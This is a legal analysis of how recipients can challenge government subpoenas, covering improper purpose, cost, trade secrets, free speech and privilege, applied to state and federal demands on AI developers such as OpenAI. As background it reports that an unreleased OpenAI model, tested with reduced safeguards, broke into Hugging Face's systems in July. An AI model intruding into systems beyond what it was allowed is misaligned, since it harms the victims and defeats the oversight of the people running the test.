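Chief Judge Colm Connolly took these steps in order in *United States of America v. Delaware Department of Labor* (D. Del. 2026), where immigration investigators wanted two quarters of wage reports for fifteen businesses. He first required the government to show that its request had a legitimate purpose, was relevant, complied with the statute and was reasonable in scope, and that it did not already have the reports. An agent swore that she was following up leads about unauthorised workers, and explained that the reports could reveal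 invalid or shared social security numbers. The state then had to prove that enforcement would abuse the court's process. Connolly dismissed its complaint about "an intense agenda of immigration enforcement" as "a political argument; not a legal one".

He did not need the presumption of regularity to reach that result, because the state already bore the burden of proving an improper purpose. The dispute is effectively over. The regional federal appeals court refused in late May to delay compliance (Delaware News, 2026), and two days later the state said it would hand over the records (Bloomberg Law, *Delaware Will Give DHS Subpoenaed Wage Records After Court Loss*, 2026).

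The presumption is also stronger than most. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary presumption in a civil case requires the opposing party to produce evidence against it but does not shift the burden of persuasion. A company that challenges an official's motives bears both burdens.

### Improper purposes

*Powell* (1964), the tax case that set out what the government must show to enforce a demand for records, also put the burden of proving an improper purpose on the recipient. The Supreme Court reasoned that a judge who enforced an abusive demand would be lending the court's power to the abuse. It gave harassment and pressure to settle a collateral dispute (one outside the investigation) as examples of improper purposes. The Court later called the recipient's burden a heavy one.

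The Ninth Circuit collected further examples in *QueerDoc*, the dispute over the Justice Department's subpoena to an online clinic. An agency may not issue a subpoena solely for a private party's benefit. An investigator may not use one to pursue a personal vendetta, an example that comes from a 1977 Alabama case between the EEOC and a Birmingham bank. A member of Congress may not direct an agency into a patently frivolous investigation, although another appeals court held in 2001 that a senator's evident hostility to the recipient was not enough. Courts also will not help an agency that obtained its evidence by fraud, deceit or trickery.

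Many of these are warnings about what would be improper, and recipients have rarely proved such a purpose. Two Boston lawyers proved one in *United States v. Gertner* (1995). They had reported large cash payments without naming the client who made them. The Internal Revenue Service said it was examining the lawyers' own taxes, but the courts concluded that this was a pretext for learning the client's name. The agency's generic affidavit, which gave no particular reason to suspect the lawyers, counted against it.

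A recipient can sometimes question the official before it has clear evidence. In *United States v. Clarke* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer may examine the responsible agents if he points to specific facts that plausibly raise an inference of bad faith. Circumstantial evidence can be enough at that stage, but a bare accusation is not. A developer's realistic first goal is therefore an hour of sworn testimony from the official who chose the requests.

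### The QueerDoc decision

QueerDoc, a practice with one doctor and one employee, prescribes puberty blockers and hormones to transgender patients in ten states. US regulators have not approved the drugs for that use, but doctors may generally prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order declaring that such treatment of children must end, and in April the attorney general, Pamela Bondi, promised that her department would end it. On 11 June the department served QueerDoc with a subpoena as part of an investigation into misleading drug labelling. In fifteen requests, the department sought billing records, staff files, and patients' names, addresses, social security numbers and medical records.

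When the clinic's lawyers asked what had prompted the investigation, a government lawyer cited the president's and Bondi's directives and gave no specific reason except the clinic's prominence. The clinic moved to quash the subpoena on 8 July. The next day the department announced that it had sent more than twenty such subpoenas, and promised to hold to account professionals who had "mutilated children". The department filed no affidavit with its response to the motion. In late September, after a Boston judge had quashed a similar subpoena, it offered a declaration setting out its suspicions about the clinic. Judge Jamal Whitehead struck out the declaration because it came too late.

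Whitehead quashed the subpoena on 27 October. He accepted that the government ordinarily need not justify opening an investigation, but he applied what he called a "more muscular review". The administration had announced that it wanted to end care that Washington and other states protect, and the department had not explained why it was investigating this clinic. He inferred that the department wanted to frighten the clinic into stopping that care.

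On 14 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed Whitehead by two votes to one. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the majority, held that ending the treatment was not an improper goal, which the clinic's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing. The president may set priorities and tell his officials to enforce existing law in line with them. Because the executive order told officials to follow the law, the court had to presume that they did. The clinic had no other evidence of bad faith, such as a competitor's involvement or an investigator's grudge. Bea thought that a court should narrow an excessive demand, not quash the whole subpoena. He also considered the late declaration, because Whitehead had demanded more justification than the law required and should have let the department supply it.

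Judge Richard Paez dissented. He would have ruled against the department even without considering its motives, because it had offered no timely evidence of relevance and so had not made its prima facie case. On motive, he relied on the officials' own statements, their changing legal theories, their decision to publicize an investigation that department policy would normally keep confidential, and the demand for patients' identities. He thought Whitehead had made a finding of fact, which an appeals court may overturn only for clear error. The majority treated it as a legal conclusion drawn from undisputed facts and gave it no deference.

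The judges disagreed most about whose purpose matters. Bea imagined a president who opposes online betting and whose officials then investigate betting companies under existing law. Paez agreed that this could be proper, but he objected to an agency setting out to ruin the companies with legal costs and looking for possible violations afterwards. In his view, courts cannot review the president's policy goals, but they must ask whether the department was honestly investigating health-care offences, because Congress allowed it to issue these subpoenas only for that purpose.

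The majority is right that hostility alone can't disqualify an investigator. Otherwise, an attorney general who campaigned on the dangers of AI could never subpoena an AI company. The majority's reliance on the order's instruction to follow the law is much weaker, since any government can add that instruction to any order.

The majority sent the case back for Whitehead to decide whether the requests are too broad or burdensome and whether patients' privacy needs protection, but told the parties to try to narrow their differences first. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated 1 November, does not list QueerDoc among the cases a larger panel has agreed to rehear, but it would not show a petition still awaiting a decision.

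For now the ruling binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It does not bind Alabama's courts, or the California state judges who would hear a dispute over California's subpoena. It matters most for the FTC's demands, which federal courts enforce. The attorneys general of California and New York, who have both subpoenaed OpenAI, signed a brief supporting the clinic. Much of their concern was federal interference with medical care that states protect, so the brief does not quite contradict their subpoenas, but OpenAI's lawyers may well cite it against them.

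### The hospital cases that went the other way

Paez counted at least seven courts that had quashed or modified these subpoenas or recommended quashing them. In the best-known ruling, in September 2025, Judge Myong Joun found an "improper purpose, motivated only by bad faith" behind the subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital, according to Debevoise's *Massachusetts Court Quashes DOJ Subpoena Targeting Transgender Care* (2025). The government had offered no affidavit or other evidence that the hospital had committed billing fraud or unlawfully promoted drugs, and he saw little connection between patients' identities and billing codes. In *Mass. Ruling May Pave New Avenue To Target Subpoenas*, Chan, Bonomo and Butze (2025) called the decision a significant departure from the courts' usual deference. The government appealed, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England,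 heard argument on 7 October 2026 but had apparently not ruled by early December.

In January 2026, a magistrate judge in Colorado recommended quashing a similar subpoena. Such a recommendation has no final effect until a district judge adopts it, and Paez's list, seven months later, cited no further order.

The Rhode Island Hospital dispute shows how much an agency can gain by choosing the court. According to the First Circuit's *In re* (2026), an order issued in May, the hospital was still negotiating over its subpoena when the Justice Department went to a federal judge in northern Texas on 30 April without notifying it. He ordered the hospital to comply the same day. Rhode Island's Child Advocate, who protects the rights of children in state care, then asked a judge in Rhode Island to intervene. That judge quashed the subpoena on 13 May, partly for improper purpose, and sharply criticised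 the department for mischaracterising the negotiations in its affidavits. The Texas judge responded by ordering the hospital to deliver the records to his court for safekeeping during the appeals.

The First Circuit refused to block that delivery because it would cause no irreparable harm if a judge held the records and withheld them from the government. In a separate opinion, Judge Joshua Dunlap went further and doubted the finding of improper purpose, since the Rhode Island judge had not analysed the government's theory that drug manufacturers had broken the law. He thought that if the theory was valid, her reasoning about purpose would fail.

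The First Circuit heard this appeal on the same day as the Boston one, while the hospital's own appeal was before the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Keeps Digging for Info About Trans Kids in Blue States* quotes Judge Lara Montecalvo asking, "Is forum shopping evidence of bad faith?" The answer could matter to AI developers because the FTC can seek enforcement wherever a company resides, is found or does business, and OpenAI has customers in every state.

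In a related dispute in New York, the Second Circuit refused in August to lift an order that keeps federal prosecutors from obtaining patient information from the hospital system NYU Langone (The Advocate, *Trans kids’ medical records remain private after Trump DOJ loses again*, 2026). If another appeals court rejects the Ninth Circuit's view in a final ruling, the Supreme Court will have a reason to take up the question. Until then, a developer's chance of proving bad faith from officials' public statements depends heavily on which court hears the case.

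### Media Matters and retaliation

A company may have a better argument if it can show that a demand was a response to its own speech. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that the social network X had placed major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued the group, and Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of it under the state's deceptive-practices law and sent it a civil investigative demand (CID). A federal judge in Washington barred him from enforcing the CID, and the federal appeals court there upheld the order in May 2025.

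In the same month, the FTC sent Media Matters a CID of its own as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. Another Washington judge blocked it in August 2025, and in October the appeals court refused to suspend her injunction while the FTC appealed. Paez cited that refusal because the appeals judges had treated the demand's broad scope as relevant evidence of pretext. But their assessment of the FTC's motives was only preliminary.

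Media Matters claimed First Amendment retaliation. Such claims ordinarily follow *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), which requires the speaker to prove that protected speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the official's action. If the speaker does, the burden of persuasion shifts to the government, which must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. *Powell* never shifts that burden. Media Matters could also sue before anyone tried to enforce the demands, because it said they were already discouraging its reporting.

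Paxton's demand is closer to Alabama's than the hospital subpoenas are, because it too came from a state attorney general using a consumer law against an organisation based elsewhere. But OpenAI would have to identify something it said that provoked Alabama. The obvious provocation was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the state could easily show that it would have investigated the break-in whatever OpenAI had said.

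### Grand juries and Florida's criminal subpoenas

Prosecutors need even less justification to obtain records through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) arose from a federal investigation in Virginia into shipments of obscene material. The grand jury subpoenaed three companies with the same owner, although only one had clearly shipped material to the district. The Supreme Court held that judges must presume a grand jury subpoena is reasonable. A recipient that disputes relevance must show there is no reasonable possibility that the category of documents will produce information relevant to the general subject of the investigation.

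This is the reverse of the order of proof for an administrative subpoena. The prosecutor does not have to make a prima facie case first, and the recipient may not know what the grand jury is investigating. The Court recognized the unfairness and suggested that a judge could require the government to reveal the general subject of the investigation before expecting the recipient to carry its burden.

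Bad motives still matter. Grand juries may not engage in "arbitrary fishing expeditions" or choose targets out of malice or an intent to harass, according to the standard quoted in the National Law Review's *Navigating DOJ and Administrative Subpoenas* (2026). In March 2026 a federal court in Washington found an improper purpose behind two criminal subpoenas in an investigation of Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and quashed them. (He has no connection with the 1964 tax case.)

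*R. Enterprises* does not directly govern Florida's criminal subpoenas to OpenAI, because the Court was interpreting a federal rule of criminal procedure and Florida is investigating under its own law. The subpoenas also appear to come from prosecutors rather than a grand jury. Florida's statutes let prosecutors summon witnesses and records during a criminal investigation, and the state's courts have compared a prosecutor who does so to a one-man grand jury. A Florida judge would therefore probably find the federal decision persuasive. The judge would also have to ensure that the demands were reasonable in scope, as the Fourth Amendment requires.

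The policies and training materials that Florida demanded plainly bear on whether ChatGPT helped a gunman, so OpenAI would have little chance of objecting on relevance. A more promising objection is that Florida used its criminal investigation to gather evidence for the civil lawsuit it filed in June, about six weeks after announcing the investigation. In *United States v. Procter & Gamble* (1958), the Supreme Court said that prosecutors who used criminal procedures this way would be flouting the policy of the law. OpenAI would need evidence of this, such as signs that prosecutors had done no criminal work with the records or that the civil lawyers had helped draft the subpoenas. The timing alone would not prove it, since one shooting can reasonably lead to both kinds of case.

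### Whether courts should presume good faith

The simplest argument for the presumption is that officials usually obey the law, so a judge who assumes that they did will usually be right. To take some invented figures, suppose that officials issue 20 of every 1,000 subpoenas for an improper purpose, and that they make hostile public statements in half of those 20 cases and a tenth of the other 980. A judge who knows only that an official made such a statement should put the chance of an improper purpose at 10 in 108, or about 9 per cent. Suppose also that an email promising the documents to a competitor exists in 5 of the 20 improper cases and one of the proper ones. A judge who sees such an email should put the chance at 5 in 6. This is roughly why the QueerDoc majority gave so little weight to policy statements and asked for evidence of a grudge or a competitor's involvement.

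Critics can answer that officials' general record is weak evidence about a particular campaign. The Justice Department sent more than twenty similar subpoenas under the same directives, and several judges who examined them found bad faith. Any estimate of the chance that one of them was improper should start from that group. Defenders reply that these judges may all have made the same legal mistake by treating a policy goal as an improper purpose. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the Rhode Island judge's complaint about inaccurate affidavits, which had nothing to do with policy.

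Judges also say that investigations need speed, and that a trial about motives before each one would stop agencies from working. The recent cases were slow anyway. Delaware received its subpoena in April 2025 and agreed to comply almost fourteen months later, and QueerDoc's dispute has lasted even longer and is unfinished. But most recipients never litigate, partly because they expect to lose, and many more would litigate if suspicion alone entitled them to question officials. Still, the need for speed doesn't excuse an agency from filing a short affidavit at the outset. The Justice Department could have done that in July 2025 and avoided much of the argument.

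The remaining argument, that recipients lose little by complying because they can raise their defences if the agency sues, works well for disputes about whether a statute applies but badly for objections to an improper purpose. Such an objection is useful mainly at the subpoena stage, because a company that has broken the law can't usually escape liability by showing that the investigators disliked it. The demand itself may also cause harm. Paez cited a news report that more than 40 hospitals had paused or stopped some of this care since the executive orders, and a later victory in court would not automatically bring those programmes back.

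Defenders of the presumption can point to narrower protections, such as an order that keeps records confidential or a judge who holds them during an appeal, as in Texas. These protect the documents but do not help a developer that abandons a testing programme because its internal warnings keep being subpoenaed. This is the weakest argument for the presumption, and a judge who takes that weakness seriously should be readier to allow the limited questioning that *Clarke* permits.

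### Three hypothetical demands

If an attorney general subpoenaed a developer's evaluation records and issued a press release the same day saying that the company had deceived the public, the company would almost certainly lose a challenge based on the press release. Accusing the company of breaking consumer law is evidence that the official is investigating a breach of that law, which the statute allows. Alabama came close to this scenario when it announced its investigation of OpenAI four days after the subpoena, accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the headline. Paez treated publicity as suspicious partly because the Justice Department's own manual discourages it, whereas elected attorneys general routinely announce investigations.

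The press release would help the company more if it stated an aim outside the statute, such as forcing the company to stop training models. Even that would not be enough under the QueerDoc majority's reasoning if the state also had a real suspicion of deception. It might be enough under the Boston judge's approach, especially if the state filed no affidavit and demanded records with no connection to consumers.

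Suppose the attorney general has drafted an AI bill, the developer lobbies against it, and a subpoena arrives three weeks after the bill fails. The timing is suggestive, but legislators and attorneys general often regulate the same companies, so coincidences are common. The requests themselves could be better evidence. If they cover lobbying plans and messages to legislators, they are hard to explain as an inquiry into deceptive claims about safety. An offer to withdraw the subpoena if the company drops its opposition would be better still, because that is almost exactly the pressure in a collateral dispute that the Court described in *Powell*.

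With evidence like that, the company should also bring a retaliation claim, since lobbying is protected speech. The attorney general's best answer would be an event that justified the inquiry on its own. If, for example, one of the developer's models had broken into another company's systems in the meantime, he could probably prove that he would have issued the subpoena anyway. He would have more trouble justifying the requests about lobbying, and a judge could strike those and enforce the rest.

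Finally, a rival's complaint to the attorney general does little to rebut the presumption of regularity, even if the rival stands to gain customers from the investigation. Investigating one company usually helps its competitors, and competitors are often the people who know enough to complain. The rival's interest matters only if it was the whole reason for the demand. In *SEC v. Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel* (1981), a steel company alleged that a senator had pushed the SEC into investigating it for a competitor's benefit. The appeals court was willing to treat an investigation as an abuse if the agency knew it was frivolous, but not if it merely began with a senator's request.

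The developer should therefore look for signs that the rival controlled the inquiry, such as requests the rival drafted, a promise to share the answers with it, or an official with a financial stake in it. Requests for model architecture or training methods would be suspicious if the stated subject was misleading advertising, because they would be far more useful to a competitor than to a consumer-protection lawyer. Without such evidence, the developer would do better to ask the judge to forbid the state from showing the developer's records to any competitor than to challenge the state's motives.

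## Objections based on cost, secrecy and free speech

A developer that can't prove the authority acted in bad faith can still argue that a demand would cost too much, expose its secrets or interfere with free speech. Because the authority has already made its prima facie case, the developer has to prove the cost, or the harm from disclosure, with its own evidence. A free-speech objection can shift the burden back to the government, but it covers few of the records that AI developers hold.

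### When a demand costs too much

The leading case on cost is *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc.* (1977), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The FTC was investigating claims that natural gas producers had under-reported their reserves to win higher regulated prices, and subpoenaed estimates going back to 1962. The trial judge cut the demand to three years and a random sample of 100 of about 225 offshore gas fields. He also let the companies keep the papers at their own offices and made the FTC pay for copies.

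The appeals court struck down all of these limits. It held that the recipient must show that a demand is unreasonable, which isn't easy when the agency has a lawful purpose and the documents are relevant to it. It noted that courts had declined to modify investigative subpoenas unless compliance threatened to "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder normal operations of a business". Expense alone does not meet that test. The demands were broad largely because the producers were large, and other companies had complied without undue effort. A developer whose models generate millions of logs can expect a similar ruling.

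But *Texaco* doesn't rule out sampling. Trial judges ordinarily have wide discretion over burden, and the judge in *Texaco* lost it because he had misunderstood what the FTC was investigating. The FTC also had a specific reason to want everything, since it planned to compare the companies' figures. Alabama could make a similar argument about the logs of the July test, because a random sample might miss the few minutes that matter. OpenAI would therefore do better to offer complete logs for chosen periods.

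A burden objection usually leads to a smaller demand, and the agency often does the narrowing itself. In *FTC v. Rockefeller* (1977), a dispute in a New York federal court over subpoenas to banks, the FTC had already narrowed some of its requests after the banks complained of the burden. Narrowing also weakens any remaining objection. Electronic Discovery Law's *FTC v. Boehringer Ingelheim Pharmaceuticals, Inc* describes a 2012 ruling in which the judge ordered a drug company to search its backup tapes, finding that it had not shown enough of a burden once the FTC had narrowed its request.

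None of these decisions binds an Alabama judge. But a judge who borrowed the federal test for relevance would probably borrow the federal test for burden too.

### What the developer has to file

A company normally supports an objection based on cost with a declaration, a sworn statement by someone who knows its systems. A lawyer's letter calling the request "extremely burdensome" does not prove the burden. The declaration should name the systems that hold the records, say how staff would search them, and estimate the number of documents, the hours of work and the cost. The estimates are more convincing if the company has run the search on a few people's files and scaled up the result. The company should also propose a narrower search and explain what the authority would lose by accepting it, since a judge who has only the original demand and a refusal will probably enforce the demand.

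Alabama's formatting rules would be easy to object to. The Alabama Attorney General told OpenAI to convert most electronic documents into individually numbered page images at 300 dots per inch. That is reasonable for emails, but it would turn a machine-readable log into a huge number of images that nobody could search properly. The state's lawyers would probably agree to take logs in their original format, as they already do for spreadsheets and databases.

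### Requests 7 and 14

In request 7, Alabama demands all materials relating to the unreleased model that took part in the July intrusion. The subpoena defines "document" at length but not "materials". Read literally, the request covers the model itself, its training data and code, every test result, the plans for selling it and every employee message that mentions it.

The following calculation uses invented figures to show how OpenAI might estimate the burden. Suppose 200 people worked on the model for a year and each has 50,000 messages and files from that time. Removing duplicates and applying search terms leaves 12 per cent of them. Contract lawyers cost $60 an hour and read 50 items an hour. Senior lawyers cost $400 an hour and check a tenth of the items at the same speed. Engineers who retrieve the records cost $300 an hour. The narrowed version covers the 25 people closest to the July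 test, for four months.

| | As written | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 10 million | about 417,000 |
| Items to read | 1.2 million | 50,000 |
| First reading | 24,000 hours, $1.44 million | 1,000 hours, $60,000 |
| Senior lawyers' check | 2,400 hours, $960,000 | 100 hours, $40,000 |
| Engineers' time | 1,200 hours, $360,000 | 100 hours, $30,000 |
| Total cost | $2.76 million | $130,000 |

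A judge is unlikely to find that $2.76 million would seriously hinder a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The company has a stronger argument about time. Forty contract lawyers working full time would need 15 weeks for the first reading, but Alabama gave OpenAI 25 days for all sixteen requests. The engineers' 1,200 hours equal six weeks of work for five people, which matters if they come from a team of 30 that is repairing the safeguards. Scripps News reported that OpenAI had halted some of its training and was tightening its testing and monitoring when the subpoena arrived. But Alabama could answer that a later deadline would solve most of this. The *Texaco* court gave the gas producers 90 days.

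A judge might also ask why OpenAI needs people to read 1.2 million documents. The company would have to show why its own AI models could not do most of the sorting. Alabama, however, might object to letting one OpenAI model select the evidence about another.

The calculation probably would not defeat request 7, but it gives a judge good reason to rewrite the request. Alabama's strongest interest is in what OpenAI knew about the model before reducing the safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said the incident showed that the company had underestimated its models' hacking abilities. That makes earlier test results, risk assessments and the approval of the July test hard to withhold. Product plans and most of the training records would add little. A judge could order the company to produce the first group within a month or so and let Alabama ask for more if those records gave it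 a reason.

OpenAI could also offer its promised technical report as a guide to the files, provided Alabama could then choose which files to inspect. An offer to produce nothing until the report is finished would be much worse, because OpenAI controls when the review ends.

Request 14 covers every record of the rules, working methods and supervision by which OpenAI tries to "ensure the safety of any evaluation" of its models. It concerns whether the tests were safe to run, for example whether a test environment could reach the internet, so it leaves out most research on how safely ChatGPT answers its users. The request is still broad, because it has no start date and covers all of the company's models, and almost any engineer's message about setting up a test relates to some practice meant to keep the test safe.

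The policies would cost little to produce, even with every earlier version, as the subpoena requires. Nearly all of the burden comes from the messages about them. Alabama used better wording in request 10, which asked only for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the damage from the intrusion. A judge could likewise order documents sufficient to show which rules applied to each hacking test since, say, January 2025, who approved exceptions and how the company checked compliance.

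A few representative staff warnings about missing rules would not show who knew what, so OpenAI should search for all of them, at least among the people who ran or approved the tests. This search is the most intrusive part of request 14, but also the part Alabama can best justify.

### Why a trade secret is not a complete defence

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. American federal courts do not recognise an absolute privilege for trade secrets. They shift the burden of proof between the two sides, as the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Centurion Industries, Inc. v. Warren Steurer and Associates* (1981).

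Centurion, which held a patent on a teaching device, sued sellers of electronic arithmetic machines for infringement. It demanded the machines' software from their manufacturer, Cybernetic Systems, which was not a party to the lawsuit. The court held that the owner of the information must first establish that it is a trade secret and that disclosure might be harmful. The burden then shifts to the requester to show that the secret is relevant and necessary to the case. If it does, the judge weighs the requester's need against the harm from disclosure.

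Nobody disputed that the software was secret, but Cybernetic lost because Centurion's experts needed it to judge whether the machines infringed the patent. The order allowed only Centurion's lawyers, its testifying experts and the federal courts to see the software. Cybernetic was entitled to 20 days' notice before any expert saw it.

Courts still take this approach. In *Buergofol GmbH v. Omega Liner Company, Inc* (2025), a patent dispute over films used in pipe liners, a trial judge ordered one company to disclose secret material only to its opponent's outside attorney. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, noted that courts do not treat trade secrets as immune from discovery.

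These were private lawsuits, in which a requester can explain what it has to prove. An investigator usually has no claim yet, so it is less clear what it would need a secret for. In *Texaco*, the court accepted that some of the producers' papers might be trade secrets but did not make the FTC prove it needed them. A developer that relies on *Centurion* against the FTC will probably be told that the confidentiality rules are sufficient protection.

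State law may help OpenAI more. Rule 507 of the Alabama Rules of Evidence lets an owner refuse to disclose a trade secret unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice. Alabama's affidavit form requires OpenAI to swear that it withheld nothing except on the basis of a legal privilege, so OpenAI could list its trade secrets as privileged, alongside any communications with its lawyers, and leave Alabama to ask a judge for them. Alabama would probably reply that the fraud exception applies because it is investigating deception, but if an accusation were enough to trigger that exception, the privilege would be useless in a consumer-protection case.

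A California court interpreted the state's similar privilege in *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a lawsuit over a tyre failure. The owner must first prove that it has a trade secret. The requester must then give specific reasons why the secret is necessary to prove or defend against a claim. If the requester does so, the owner can try to show that a protective order would not be enough.

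### Model weights and unreleased test sets

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, remove its safeguards and offer it to others. A developer should easily be able to prove that its weights are secret and that disclosing them would cause harm, particularly if the model has strong hacking abilities. Alabama told OpenAI to deliver its electronic files on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive, which would be a reckless way to move the weights of such a model.

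The state would have great difficulty showing that it needed a copy of the model. The logs record what the model did in July, and OpenAI's test results are better evidence of what the company knew. Yeary, on the Drug and Device Law blog, describes a comparable dispute over a manufacturer's computer design files. The manufacturer had handed over drawings and specifications but resisted producing the files because, its engineers explained, counterfeiters could use them to make parts. The judge put the burden on the plaintiff to show that she needed the files, and her own expert had managed without such files in earlier cases. If an authority did need to test a model's behaviour, its expert could run agreed tests on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

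Unreleased test sets, the tasks that developers use to measure what a model can do, are a harder case. They lose much of their value if they leak, because a model trained on the answers scores well without having the ability. A set of hacking tasks may also contain working methods of attack. But an investigator has a better reason to see test sets than weights. If OpenAI says it tested a model thoroughly, nobody can judge that claim without knowing how hard the tasks were. A judge could order the company to hand over a selection of tasks, or let the state's expert read the whole set at the company's offices.

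The FTC's confidentiality rules make secrecy a weak reason to refuse its demands. In *Texaco*, the court required the FTC to give a company ten days' notice before showing outsiders a document marked confidential. Congress put a similar rule in the FTC Act in 1980, giving the company time to ask a judge to stop the disclosure. The FTC may not publish trade secrets at all, and the public cannot use freedom-of-information law to obtain material gathered through civil investigative demands. A federal employee who leaks trade secrets can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year.

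These rules have gaps that matter to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can share the material with state attorneys general who certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. It can also give the material to Congress but must tell the company. The rules don't deal with theft by hackers, which is the main danger with weights. Alabama offered no confidentiality terms in its subpoena. OpenAI should ask for a written agreement that limits sharing, requires notice before disclosure and sets security standards for storage.

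### When the government must justify a demand

In the 1950s Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, tried to stop the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from operating in the state and demanded the names and addresses of its members there. The NAACP handed over other records but withheld the names, and an Alabama court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The US Supreme Court unanimously set the contempt ruling aside in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), which Justia's *Right of Association* treats as the start of the constitutional freedom of association. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became public had lost their jobs and received threats. Alabama said it wanted the names to find out whether the group was doing business there illegally, but the Court did not think they would help.

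An organisation that relies on this case must show that the demand would discourage people from joining or supporting it. The burden then moves to the government, which must show that the demand is closely related to a sufficiently important interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's rule that charities must give the state the names of their largest donors. California said it needed the names to police fraud, but its investigators had rarely used them. The state had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms online. According to a summary by the legal publisher Carolina Academic Press, the Court required the state to tailor such rules narrowly and did not make the charities prove that their donors risked retaliation.

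Most safety documentation falls outside this protection. An evaluation log reveals no one's political associations, and a company's commercial dealings with its staff and customers get much less protection than an advocacy group's membership. Alabama's request for the names of employees who raised concerns resembles the NAACP demand, but it is aimed at witnesses to a commercial company's conduct. The employees might have a claim if they had organised to campaign on AI safety, but the claim would belong to them, and it would be odd for their employer to raise it.

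OpenAI would have a better argument if an authority demanded its lobbying plans or its correspondence with advocacy groups. An outside evaluator might have the strongest claim. If the FTC, which plans to send demands to third parties, asked a non-profit research group for its donors' names, the FTC would have to justify that request under *Bonta*, but it could still demand the group's test results on an OpenAI model.

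### First Choice

On 2 December 2025 the Supreme Court heard argument in a modern version of the NAACP dispute. The case concerns First Choice, a religious non-profit that opposes abortion and runs five pregnancy centres in New Jersey. In 2023 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed the group under consumer-protection law for information including its donors' names, addresses and employers. He thought its fundraising pages might have misled donors. The state had received no complaints from the public about First Choice, according to McDonnell (2026), an analysis for Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group that backed First Choice in court.

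First Choice sued in federal court. The lower courts dismissed the lawsuit as too early because no judge had yet ordered the group to comply, which is also why Google lost against Mississippi's attorney general. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by nine votes to none in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), named for Platkin's successor, Jennifer Davenport. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the demand itself injured the group, because reasonable donors would be less willing to give while it was outstanding. Platkin's promise to keep the names private did not remove that injury. Gorsuch asked whether the same promise would have been enough in *NAACP v. Alabama*.

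The Court held only that First Choice had standing, meaning a real enough injury to sue, and did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. The evidence of injury was modest, consisting of statements from donors that they would have been less likely to give and one from the director that the subpoena made it harder to find new donors. The next day, Davenport asked the state court to rule on whether the subpoena was enforceable, according to a letter quoted in The Western Journal's *Blue State Continues Attacking Pregnancy Centers After Recent Supreme Court Ruling* (2026). In June, First Choice again asked the federal judge to block the subpoena, as Baranauckas (2026) reported in *Anti-Abortion Group Renews Bid To Block NJ's Info Demand*.

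The law firm King & Spalding, in *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), expects the ruling to give companies more leverage in negotiations, but cautions that its value outside First Amendment disputes is unsettled. An AI developer that objects only to cost or the loss of trade secrets probably gains little from the ruling. The Court distinguished *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), where the plaintiffs had complained of harm they might suffer if a court later enforced a subpoena. Expense and lost secrets are mostly harms of this kind, since a company can avoid them by not complying until a judge orders it to. OpenAI would face a further difficulty because New Jersey threatened First Choice with contempt, while Alabama's subpoena commands compliance but names no penalty.

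It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to federal demands. The Trump administration supported First Choice but argued that different rules govern federal agencies' own subpoenas, according to *Supreme Court lets faith-based pregnancy centers fight subpoena on First Amendment grounds* (Fritze, 2026). The FTC would probably make that argument against OpenAI or Anthropic and add that Congress requires companies to take their objections to the Commission first.

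### Self-incrimination

A company cannot refuse to produce documents on the ground that they might incriminate it. The Supreme Court has denied corporations the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). An executive cannot use his own protection to withhold the company's files either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two small companies argued that handing over their records would incriminate him. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that he had to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had handed them over.

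For an AI developer, the rule matters most in Florida's criminal investigation. OpenAI has to produce records that might help convict it, unless another objection succeeds. Its employees can still refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them, so an engineer who feared prosecution could decline to sign a sworn statement about the search for documents. The company would then have to find someone else to sign it.

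## Privilege for incident investigations and internal safety reviews

A valid claim of attorney-client privilege keeps a document from the state altogether, no matter how much the state needs it, whereas objections about cost or trade secrets usually lead to a narrower demand or a confidentiality order. Courts therefore interpret the privilege narrowly and make the company prove each element.

### What the company has to prove

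Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and its lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or its consultants prepared because they expected litigation. Work-product protection is weaker, because the other side can obtain the documents by showing that it has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, judges very rarely order a company to hand over its lawyers' opinions.

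Suppose OpenAI proved that a security firm wrote a report on the July intrusion because OpenAI expected lawsuits. Alabama might still obtain the firm's factual findings if OpenAI had since overwritten the logs that the firm examined. If the logs survived, the state would have trouble showing that it needed the report.

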